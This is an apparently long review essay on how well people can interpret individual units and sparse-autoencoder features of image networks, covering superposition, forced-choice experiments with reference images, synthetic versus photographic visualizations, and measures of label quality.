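Reference images that look different can still activate a feature for the same reason. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature of a diffusion model, a type of image-generating network. The dataset images that activate this feature share no object or texture, but they are all composed along the same diagonal. Someone who compares the objects would probably conclude that the feature has no meaning. The synthetic images show the diagonal more clearly, as colorful strokes running from the top left to the bottom right.

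Evidence can also conflict within one trial, when a query image resembles both the strongly and the weakly activating references, as with the frog in the laboratory study. The conflict comes from the particular photographs, so a different query image for the same unit might resemble only one set of references.

The reference images for a polysemantic unit show unrelated things, so no single description covers them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a well-known example, a unit of Inception V1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. If six of nine references show cats and three show cars, one person may write "cats" and treat the cars as noise, while another looks for something that cats and cars share. The first person will then choose wrongly when the query image shows a car.

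Wrong answers in a forced-choice task don't show which of these problems caused them. It is especially hard to tell a polysemantic unit from a unit whose images share an unnamed property, because confirming that a unit is polysemantic requires showing that its images share no such property.

### Superposition

One proposed cause of polysemantic units is superposition. According to this hypothesis, when there are more features worth detecting than units, a network represents each feature as a pattern of responses across several units, and these patterns overlap.

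Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with two units that represent five concepts. If the five are evenly spaced directions around a circle, the units respond as follows:

| Feature in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The two responses together identify the feature, but either one alone is ambiguous. Unit 2 responds most strongly to B, but it responds equally to C when C is 1.6 times as pronounced. The unit's reference images could therefore show both, even if B and C are unrelated.

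With superposition, two features together can occasionally look like a third. If B and E appear in the same image, the responses add up to 0.62 and 0, which looks like a faint A. But if each feature appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, B and E appear together in only one image in 10,000. Errors that infrequent probably do little harm to a network's performance, so superposition is most plausible for rare features.

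### Single units against dictionary features

If superposition is common, people should find directions that combine several units easier to interpret than the units themselves. Researchers find these directions with dictionary learning methods such as sparse autoencoders. Dictionary learning is older than its use on neural networks, and Chiaburu and colleagues trace it to work from the late 1990s that described natural images as sums of a few patterns.

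Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether dictionary features help people. They started with 80 units each from ResNet-50 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and collected the activations of the unit's whole layer in a table A. They then approximated the table as a product:

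A ≈ Z · Dᵀ

The method, non-negative matrix factorization, allows no negative numbers in Z or D. Each of the ten columns of D is a dictionary feature, and Z records how strongly each one is present. The researchers kept the feature that was most often the strongest among the 300 images, then ranked the images again by that feature.

The experiments compare a unit with the most common pattern among the images that activate it most strongly. If the unit responds to both cats and cars, the dictionary feature might represent only cats.

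The task was the usual forced choice with strong and weak references. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with single units or all with dictionary features. The researchers recruited 481 people online, and 392 completed the study successfully.

In the first experiment, the weak references often showed different kinds of objects from the strong ones, which made it easier to answer by elimination. In one trial, participants could answer just by seeing that the unit was not about monkeys. For the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose weak references from the same ImageNet categories as the strong ones, or from a broader category if they couldn't find enough.

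| Network | Weak references | Accuracy, single units | Accuracy, dictionary features | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% | 3.12 |
| ResNet-50 | Same categories as the strong references | 76.2% | 85.1% | 4.83 |
| VGG16 | Same categories as the strong references | 77.1% | 81.5% | 2.46 |

The margins of error are about 1.5 points either way. The z values come from a rank test comparing two groups. If the groups were equally large, a z of 4.83 means that a randomly chosen person from the dictionary group would do better than one from the other group about 75% of the time. For the other two experiments, the figures are about 66% and 63%.

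Dictionary features therefore help, but people also did fairly well without them. In the second experiment, dictionary features cut errors by more than a third, from 23.8% to 14.9%, as we would expect if mixed references cause some of the errors. But the researchers didn't measure how mixed each unit's references were, so we can't tell whether the most mixed units gained the most. Dictionary features might also be easier because they correspond more closely to familiar objects. Their advantage grew with depth, which fits both explanations. Accuracy for dictionary features rose with layer depth (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while the correlations for single units were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

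The experiments with matched categories also come closest to testing conflicting evidence, because a query image can then share its category with both sets of references. Compared with the first experiment, accuracy was 2.6 points lower for single units in ResNet-50 and 1.6 points higher for dictionary features. Neither difference is much larger than its margin of error of about 2 points, so a shared category alone doesn't seem to confuse people much. However, Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and suspect that the matching only partly worked.

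Mixed units can also distort comparisons between networks. People did about equally well on single units from ResNet-50 and VGG16, but they did better on dictionary features from ResNet-50 (85.1%) than on those from VGG16 (81.5%). The published p-value of 0.016 is for a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The researchers also used Hoyer sparsity to measure whether each dictionary feature is concentrated in one unit or spread over many. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet-50's features are spread over slightly more units. If this reflects more superposition, tests of single units make ResNet-50 look less interpretable than it is.

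### Nine networks and 767 units

Colin and colleagues took their ResNet-50 units from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the largest collection of human answers about single units. It covers GoogLeNet, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, three versions of ResNet-50 and two versions of a vision transformer. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and larger training datasets make units easier to interpret. One reason to expect this of larger networks is that they have more units, so they have less need to mix several features in one unit, which is called superposition.

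The researchers randomly selected 84 units per network and collected 30 answers for each combination of unit and reference type, three for each of ten image sets. More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The published dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, covers 767 units and contains over 130,000 answers, each with the person's confidence and reaction time. The results are based on the 76,000 answers that passed all quality checks.

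Scale didn't improve accuracy, which was about 80% with natural exemplars for every network. The two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. However, accuracy varied considerably between units within every network.

The researchers expected units to be easier to interpret if the response was concentrated in one place, which is directly relevant to small features. To test whether this explained the differences, they measured the average local contrast in each unit's response maps. The rank correlation between contrast and accuracy ranged from −0.24 to 0.14 across the convolutional networks. With 84 units, chance produces correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction, so there is no sign of a consistent relationship. Two measures of how rarely a unit responds didn't predict accuracy either.

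This null result contrasts with the strong correlation between locality and click scores across six networks in 2026. It comes from comparing individual units, which is an advantage, but local contrast is only a rough stand-in for the size of the decisive feature. The researchers also averaged local contrast over all validation images, including the many in which the feature is probably missing. With thirty answers per unit, the standard error is about 7 points, which would hide a weak relationship but probably not a strong one.

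### Harder query images

The 80% accuracy in the main experiment is less reassuring than it sounds because the query images were extreme cases. The strongly activating one came from the 200 images that activated the unit most, out of more than a million. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the same reference images but with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations. They did this for two networks, ResNet-50 and the version of it trained on images with captions (CLIP).

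The researchers describe the change from the easy to the medium task as small, but it is large in terms of rank. The last column below shows how far apart the two query images' activations would be if activations followed a bell curve and the weak query came from the matching point at the low end.

| Task | Source of the strong query image | Images that activate the unit more, per million | Gap between queries, in standard deviations |
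|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The 200 strongest images | Fewer than 200 | About 7 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 10,000 | 4.7 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 50,000 | 3.3 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 150,000 | 2.1 |

Accuracy with natural exemplars dropped sharply from the easy to the medium task and kept falling as the tasks became harder. With synthetic images, it was close to 50% in the medium task. The researchers left synthetic images out of the harder tasks because accuracy with them was already fairly low in the easy one. Accuracy fell as the tasks became harder for almost every unit. The size of the drop had little to do with how well people did on the unit in the easy task, so doing well there did not necessarily mean that they understood the unit broadly.

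By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at all difficulty levels. The researchers repeated the analysis with those 63, and accuracy fell just as quickly.

The researchers also considered whether the harder tasks were unfair. If strong and moderate activations formed separate peaks, the references and queries might show different behaviors of the unit. They plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units, and each had a single peak with a smooth tail. This rules out clearly separated groups, but not a mixture of features, because the responses to two features can overlap enough to form one smooth curve.

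### Why the strongest images can hide a mixture

Suppose a unit responds to two unrelated features, A and B, and each appears in 10,000 of a million images. Its activation averages 10 on images with A and 6 on images with B, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. On all other images, its activation is below 8.

Among the 200 strongest images, about 0.3 would show B on average. Nine references from this group would almost certainly all show A, and people would agree on a label for A. The 99th percentile is exactly 8, where images with A and images with B are equally common. Half of the query images in the medium task would therefore show B, which the references never showed. Someone who understood A perfectly would have to guess on these and would score about 75% instead of 100%.

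Accuracy would also fall for a unit with only one feature, if that feature is rare. If it appears in 0.5% of images, the image at the 99th percentile doesn't contain it, so people have nothing to recognize. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that people can't predict moderate responses from extreme examples, but not how many units are polysemantic. Researchers could tell whether a unit has one rare feature or several features by looking at what the images at the 99th percentile contain.

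Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how the evidence can change with activation. They used a diffusion model to generate images that activate a DINOv3 feature to different degrees. At lower activations, the images show green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, and often no ball. At high activations, they consistently show a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the images with the highest activations would name the ball and miss the court. The label "tennis" would cover both, though, so this is a milder case than cats and cars. It is also a single example, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

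### GPT-5.4 as the judge

Zhou and colleagues also compared 100 randomly chosen DINOv3 neurons with 100 sparse autoencoder features. For each one, they gave the language model GPT-5.4 four images and had it name their shared concept and rate from 1 to 4 how clearly the images showed it. They counted a score above 2.5 as a success.

| | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
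| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

The 46-percentage-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, and much larger than the 4 to 9 point accuracy gap that Colin and colleagues found with people. The two results are hard to compare because the tasks differ. A person who recognizes half of what a unit responds to can still choose the right query image most of the time, but might rate the images low for clarity.

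The pilot may also be weak evidence about people. All its images were generated, so a low score could mean that the generator struggled with a neuron. No person rated the neurons, though four people rated generated images for autoencoder features in a separate test, with individual averages from 2.31 to 3.57. GPT-5.4 averaged 2.90 in that test too, so the pilot may have reused the same features. If it did, the comparison favors the features, because the researchers chose them from those with high activations but chose the neurons at random.

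### Are the units as mixed as they look?

In the October 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most units have one main meaning and that researchers mistook many of them for mixtures. The main example is the cat-and-car unit, which a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented as a mixture. Looking at the same grid again, Cammarata saw within seconds that the images shared a V shape.

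Several observations fit this. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. But according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to say that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their shared feature.

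So one expert interpreted the same images in two different ways, years apart. On the new interpretation, the reference images for the most famous polysemantic unit are diverse but share an element that is hard to name. Cammarata concludes more generally that calling a unit polysemantic often reflects the observer more than the unit.

The evidence for the broader claim comes from language models. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a large open model: about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one end of a neuron's activation range, either strongly positive or strongly negative. Counting poles separately affects these figures, because a neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to another counts as two poles with one job each, whereas a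 researcher who looks at both ends together might call it a mixture. If a neuron's two poles were independent, the 90% figure would mean that both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons.

Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, have one main meaning. Hindustan Times reports that an earlier project by Cammarata at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The two percentages come from different tools and standards, so they don't show that the neurons are 40 times cleaner than people thought. As thezvi points out, comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B is even less appropriate because the models differ too.

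Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. This supports part of this view, since it suggests that tracing what a model computes doesn't always require a dictionary. The result doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a computation can involve only a few neurons that each do several things.

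The main disagreement is about what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes neurons that come to detect more things during training, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". The full phrase doesn't contain "iy", but "diy" connects the two, so Cammarata counts this as one neuron with a few related meanings. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers this definition too loose and thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

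Who is right about this doesn't matter much for agreement between interpreters. Someone who sees examples of "iy" and "do it yourself" side by side doesn't know the neuron's history, so unless they can recognize a common origin from the examples, they will find the evidence just as confusing as if the two were unrelated.

### What carries over to vision

The lesson from the cat-and-car unit applies directly because that unit belongs to an image network. Before calling a unit polysemantic, one should look for shared shapes, poses and compositions as well as shared objects. Cammarata reports that more than a hundred of the roughly seven thousand units in Inception V1 detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

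The 90% estimate comes from a language model with far more neurons, so it doesn't apply to a small image network from 2014. Cammarata argues that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which would make the same result unlikely in the smaller network.

The usual experiment with images already separates a unit's positive and negative poles. In the nine-network study, the "weak" references were the images that activated a unit most negatively, so participants saw both ends of its range, one on each side of the screen.

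Evidence from vision is mixed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders can split some polysemantic units of InceptionV1 into parts with a clearer meaning, and that they revealed curve detectors no single unit had shown. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons explain AlexNet worse than principal components, which are directions that capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible.

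Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, suggest that both sides may be partly right. They looked for neurons that respond alike in independently trained models, including image models with up to 5 billion parameters. These shared neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest remain less selective. The number of shared neurons grows as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many shared ones, so their share of the total would fall by half or more. If people find shared neurons easier to interpret, a random sample from a larger network would contain fewer easy units, but those units would be clearer. The two effects could roughly cancel out, which might be why Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from scale.

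An experiment could also test a disputed unit directly. For the cat-and-car unit, one query image could show a round-faced cat and the other a V-shaped flame. Participants who think the unit detects cats would choose the cat, and those who think it detects V shapes would choose the flame. The network's response would show which interpretation predicts better, and the split between participants would show how consistently the reference images lead people to the same interpretation.

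## How does the presentation of the images change people's answers?

Tests of how people interpret a unit differ in how many reference images they show, whether they include weakly activating ones, and whether they use photographs or synthetic images. In one experiment, people's accuracy on units of the same network ranged from 64% to 91% depending on these choices.

### One reference image or nine

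In that experiment, the second by Borowski and colleagues, ten people who knew convolutional networks and 13 laypeople judged 80 randomly drawn units of Inception V1. The researchers compared four presentation schemes: one strongly activating image, one strongly and one weakly activating image, nine strongly activating images, and nine of each kind. Every participant used all four schemes, with a different set of 20 units for each. The researchers rotated the sets between participants so that no scheme had easier units. Each person answered 160 main trials, 20 with natural and 20 with synthetic images per scheme.

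| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | 73% (±4) | 64% (±5) |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 91% (±3) | 72% (±4) |

The researchers plot the results for the two schemes in between but don't give the numbers. Adding more images, or adding weak images, tended to raise accuracy, and accuracy was higher with natural images than with synthetic ones in all four schemes.

If people answered independently and all trials were equally hard, their agreement (kappa) would rise from 0.21 with one natural image to 0.67 with the full set. For synthetic images, it would rise from 0.08 to 0.19. Two studies of the same network could therefore report very different levels of agreement just because one showed more images.

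Borowski and colleagues compared only the accuracy of experts and laypeople. The actual agreement can probably still be recovered from this experiment. Both groups saw the same images, so up to ten expert–layperson pairs answered identical trials.

The researchers had expected experts to do better than non-experts, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With 160 answers per person, sampling noise alone would hide a gap of up to about three points, so the result rules out a large advantage but not a small one. Familiarity with feature visualization didn't help consistently either. Experts with more of it were less accurate with synthetic images in the first experiment and more accurate in the second.

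Nine images probably help because they rule out things that appear with the decisive feature by chance. Suppose a photograph contains the decisive feature and 19 other things, each of which appears in any other reference image half of the time. On average, only 0.07 of those 19 things would appear in all nine images. But something that accompanies the decisive feature in 95% of photographs would still appear in all nine 66% of the time. Eyes hardly ever appear without a face, so even ninety photographs of faces can't show whether a unit responds to the eye or the face. More images of the same kind therefore help least when the decisive feature is a small part of something larger.

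### Do weak images help people understand the unit?

Borowski and colleagues varied the weak references because a few participants in the first experiment had called them crucial for ruling out the wrong query image. The researchers call this the "exclusion criterion".

Weak images could also help people understand the unit. If a unit responds to feathers, a weakly activating close-up of a beak would show that beaks aren't the cause. But the weak references are unlikely to include such near misses, because the researchers chose the images with the lowest activations, whether or not they resembled the strong ones. The typical weak reference has little in common with the strong ones, so it is more useful for ruling out answers than for finding out which part of a bird matters.

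A simple model shows how much elimination could contribute. Let p be the probability that a person recognizes the strong query image from the strong references, and q the probability that the person recognizes the weak query image from the weak references. If the two are independent and people guess when they recognize neither, accuracy is

a = 1 − (1 − p) · (1 − q) / 2

An accuracy of 91% requires p and q of only 58% each. Without the weak references, the same person would score 79%.

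The control experiment by Colin and colleagues, described at the start, measures this effect directly, because p should be close to zero when the strong references are uninformative. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people, 95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials with 46 people, 95% interval 51.3% to 55.9%). If p is zero, q in the model is 20% for ResNet-50 and 7% for the transformer.

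The control doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of elimination. It had no condition without references, so some of the ten points for ResNet-50 could come from cues in the query images themselves. Participants also didn't know that the strong references were uninformative, and may have tried to match a query image to them. Such attempts would add random answers and make elimination look weaker than it is.

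The control also doesn't rule out that weak references help in ways other than elimination when people can compare them with informative strong references.

### What the control does to earlier scores

Most forced-choice studies compare accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing. If people can reach 60% by elimination alone on one network and 54% on another, equal scores don't mean that they understood the two networks equally well.

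Zimmermann and colleagues had found an accuracy of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32 in their study of nine networks. Colin and colleagues subtract the control scores, and the order reverses:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with informative strong references | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative strong references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
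| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The reversal depends on how we correct for the baseline. Subtracting it favors the network with the lower baseline, which has more room to improve. The transformer could gain at most 46 points and ResNet-50 at most 40. The last row divides each network's gain by its maximum, which gives p in the model above, and the two networks are then practically tied.

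Sampling noise also makes the transformer's 3-point advantage uncertain. The advantage is calculated from four percentages, and its standard error is almost 2 points even if all units are equally hard. The control is convincing evidence that the baselines differ, but not that people understand the transformer better. Most differences between the nine networks were also not significant, even before any correction.

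The same problem affects every forced-choice score in which participants saw weak references, including the comparison of single units with dictionary features. It doesn't affect the occlusion task, which used only strong references. Subtracting ten points from the affected scores wouldn't be a reliable correction, because Colin and colleagues ran the control on only two networks and with natural images.

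The correction matters most for low scores. If Inception V1 had the same 60% baseline as ResNet-50, rather than 50%, the share of trials left open by elimination on which natural references provided the answer would fall from 82% to 78%, given their accuracy of 91%. For synthetic references, with an accuracy of 72%, the share would fall from 44% to 30%, so the relative advantage of natural images would grow.

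Elimination could also hide how hard small features are to notice. If a unit responds to eyes and its weak references show empty fields, people can reject the query image with a field without noticing the eyes. This could partly explain the eye unit's ordinary scores in the first laboratory experiment, which would make them even weaker evidence about whether people identified the decisive feature.

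### Why photographs usually beat synthetic images

People were more accurate with natural exemplars than with synthetic images for every network that Zimmermann and colleagues compared. One of these was an adversarially robust ResNet-50, trained so that tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes are less likely to fool it. Gradient ascent on ordinary networks tends to find such changes instead of recognizable patterns, so a robust network should produce clearer synthetic images. People did score significantly higher with its synthetic images than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but natural exemplars were still far more helpful.

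Units that people found easy with one type of image were not reliably easy with the other. The two scores were moderately correlated for a few networks, but there was no general trend. A label such as "hard to interpret" therefore depends on both the unit and how it is shown.

Photographs have an advantage partly because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that this doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the purpose of interpreting a unit is to explain how it behaves on natural images. This is a good defense of the task, but a person could also match a query image to natural references by their overall content. If all nine references show dogs on grass, a query image with a dog on grass is the obvious choice, whether the unit responds to ears, fur or grass. A synthetic image that contains only ears doesn't allow this kind of matching. Some of the advantage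 could therefore come from the surroundings of the decisive feature rather than a better understanding of it.

The extreme activations of synthetic images could be another reason. To test this, Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization once a synthetic image activated the unit about as strongly as the natural exemplars. These images had little color contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Strong activations seem necessary for a readable image with this method, at least with the usual settings.

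Those settings come mostly from work on a single network, GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues had to develop a procedure to choose the number of optimization steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network. Natural exemplars don't need this tuning, so poorly chosen settings could explain some of the gap on newer networks, but they are unlikely to explain much of it on GoogLeNet.

### Better synthetic images

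Fel and colleagues developed their method, MACO, partly because the older method by Olah and colleagues produces images full of high-frequency patterns when used on newer networks. For their occlusion experiment, they recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. The rest each completed 57 trials, which covered 19 output-layer units, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

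People saw four synthetic images made with the older method, four made with MACO, or none. Another group saw MACO images with a transparency mask, which hides the areas that mattered little during the optimization. The researchers report the differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The last column converts them to accuracy for a hypothetical group that is right on 60% of trials without images.

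| Reference images | Log-odds compared with no images | Accuracy if people score 60% without images |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.26 (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

MACO clearly beat the older method, with or without the mask. The result for the older method is unclear, but a small benefit is quite plausible. I calculated the 0.26 from the published differences, which have standard errors of 0.13. It is about two standard errors from zero and is not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

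The mask didn't help. The MACO group that saw it did slightly worse than the group that didn't, though the difference was not significant. In the earlier occlusion experiment, blurring the references to emphasize the relevant region also brought no clear gain.

The way the researchers built the query images also had a large effect. In a pilot with 42 people, they placed one square where it lowered the unit's activation most and another where it lowered it least. The second square often landed on the background, and people who saw no reference images were right on 83% of trials. A score that high can mean that people understand a unit well or that the question is too easy. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore placed the second square on a different object or on another part of the same object.

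Excluding people who scored below chance could also distort a study of agreement, because some of them may have shared a wrong interpretation.

The experiment had no group with natural exemplars, so it doesn't show whether MACO images are better than photographs. The user study for *VITAL*, which had 58 participants, had the same limitation. Participants rated VITAL's images higher than MACO's, and their free descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the correct category, by more than 0.2 in median similarity.

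Unlike the other methods, *VITAL* adjusts an image until the responses in several layers are distributed like the responses to real images. For units inside the network, the real images are the crops that activate the unit most. In one part of the study, people rated how well the synthetic images matched such crops. A method that imitates the crops has an advantage in that comparison, even if people learn nothing more about the unit.

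The method could still be useful for small features. It discourages repeated patterns unless they also occur in the real images, so a single eye should appear once, among other things. It also gives less weight to parts of the response that don't contribute to the unit, such as the response to the grass around a bird. Whether people then identify small features more accurately is an open question.

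### When a synthetic image misleads

If a synthetic image shows something the unit doesn't respond to in photographs, people can agree on a description and all be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built such units by adding a small circuit to Inception V1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. One of these units responds to feathers in photographs but to donuts during feature visualization, so its synthetic image shows a donut. The detector was right on 99.49% of test images, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7% when they replaced all the output units in this way.

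Another manipulation exploits the fact that synthetic images activate units far more strongly than ordinary photographs do. The researchers added components to a layer of ResNet-50 that become active only at these much stronger responses. All 512 units of that layer then had nearly the same synthetic image, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Both tricks require tampering with the network, so neither shows that ordinary synthetic images mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues therefore examined an ordinary network, Inception V1. For each output unit, they compared every layer's responses to the unit's synthetic image with its responses to photographs of the unit's category. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is the level for two photographs of the same category and 0 is the level for photographs of different categories.

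In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that the synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an airplane would be. In the last third, it increased. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images.

The evidence from people doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Participants with synthetic references predicted the responses to photographs well above chance in both laboratory experiments, so the synthetic images must contain some relevant information. The check also covers only one visualization method and only output units, for which the correct category is known. It gives good reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show which intermediate units they affect.

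Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well extreme images can predict a unit's other responses. Suppose a unit's response ranges from 0 to 10, and a person knows exactly which images produce the 0 and the 10. The safest prediction for any new image is 5, which can be wrong by up to 5. No method can guarantee a smaller error if all we know besides this is that the unit belongs to a neural network, because another unit could have the same two extreme images and very different responses in between. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the new image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

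The images that produce a unit's most extreme responses, whether synthetic or natural, don't guarantee anything about its moderate responses. This argument concerns the worst case, and real units may be much more regular. But it fits the fact that accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose less extreme query images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthetic images for exploring ideas but not for confirming them, and only in combination with other evidence such as dataset images. They add that someone with access to the network can manipulate natural exemplars as well.

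### How large the images are on the screen

Borowski and colleagues used a chin rest to keep participants 60 centimeters from the screen, where one degree of the visual field covered about 41 pixels. If each image pixel took up one screen pixel, an eye 20 pixels wide in the image would span about half a degree (20 / 41 = 0.49).

The study doesn't state how large the images appeared on screen. The network processed images 224 pixels wide, and the screen was 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If the references formed a three-by-three grid on each side, with the query images in a column between them, the display was seven images wide and three high. At native size, the images would have fit, taking up 1,568 by 672 pixels. If all the images were the same size, they could have been at most 274 pixels wide.

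| Width of each image on the screen | Width of the 20-pixel eye on the screen | Share of the visual field |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 9 pixels | 0.2 degrees |
| 150 pixels | 13 pixels | 0.3 degrees |
| 224 pixels (native size) | 20 pixels | 0.5 degrees |
| 274 pixels (widest that fits) | 24 pixels | 0.6 degrees |

People with normal vision can distinguish details of about one sixtieth of a degree when they look straight at them. All participants had normal or corrected vision, and one screen pixel was slightly larger than this limit, so at native size they could see practically everything in the image file if they looked at the right place. The display was about 46 degrees wide, too wide for them to inspect all 20 images at once.

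The displayed size of the images varies in the online studies, so two people could disagree about a unit because one saw an eye at half the size the other did. Colin and colleagues at least excluded phones by requiring a laptop or desktop computer.

None of the unit studies described here compared image sizes on screen or compared cropped reference images with whole ones, and none reports letting people zoom in. Blurred references and heatmaps come closest to such a test, but both leave the relevant region at its original size. Colin and colleagues did compare crops with full images, but only when a computer scored the descriptions, not when people wrote them.

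Enlarging and cropping a photograph would test different explanations for why people overlook small features. Enlarging leaves the 20-pixel eye at 0.8% of the image's area. Cropping to a 60-pixel square around the eye raises its share to 11%, and enlarging this crop to 224 pixels would make the eye 75 pixels wide. If people overlook small features because they can't see them, enlarging the photograph should be enough. If people overlook them because the image has many other candidates, only cropping should help. Neither would show whether the unit responds to the eye or to the skin around it.

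Enlarging an image has limited benefit because it doesn't add detail. Showing the original photograph at a higher resolution would add some, but people would then see details that the network never received. Crops have a similar problem if the unit's response depends on the surroundings, so researchers would have to check that a crop still activates it.

*VITAL* includes a step that could make this easier. It cuts training images into patches, enlarges them, and ranks them by their average activation, keeping at most one patch per photograph. An eye that barely affects the average for a whole photograph can fill much of a patch, so this ranking is less biased against small features. However, enlarging the patch also enlarges the eye, and a unit that responds only to small eyes may not respond to it. Using patches of several sizes would show whether size affects the unit's response.

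## How many raters does a reliable reading need, and can software replace them?

Even when researchers present the images clearly, someone has to check the resulting label, and checkers make mistakes. Researchers usually show paid workers the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this tests only half of what a label should do.

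### Why the strongest images are not enough

A good label tells us which images activate a unit and which don't, but workers who see only strongly activating images can't check the second part. They can measure recall (how often activating images contain the labeled thing) but not precision (how often images containing that thing activate the unit).

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined neuron and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds only to the three pets. The last column below is the number of images that both show the thing and trigger a response, divided by the number that show the thing, trigger a response, or both.

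| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, so workers who saw only the top images would rate it as highly as "pet".

The researchers then tested 18 measures of label quality in two ways. They removed half of a correct label's marks at random to imitate a label that is too narrow, and added wrong marks to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable measure's score should fall in both tests. Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and two that combine precision and recall (the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve).

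The forced-choice task resembles AUC, a measure that failed. AUC is the probability that an activating image gets a higher score than a non-activating one. Suppose a unit responds to 1% of images, and a label covers those images plus an equal number of others. The label is wrong for half of the images it covers, but its AUC is still 0.995, because a randomly chosen non-activating image is rarely one of those errors.

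For small features, even the better measures need accurate answers from workers. Suppose 1,000 images contain eyes, 1,100 contain faces and 5,000 contain animals, and a unit responds to eyes. "Animal" has a precision of 20% and is easy to reject. "Face" has a precision of 91%, so workers' error rate would have to be well below 10% to distinguish it from "eye".

### How often workers are wrong

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often raters make mistakes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a label and 15 photographs and selected those that contained the labeled thing. In a validation test with ten neurons of ResNet-50, nine workers judged each of 600 images per neuron, and the researchers compared the answers with ImageNet's categories. The workers erred about 23% of the time.

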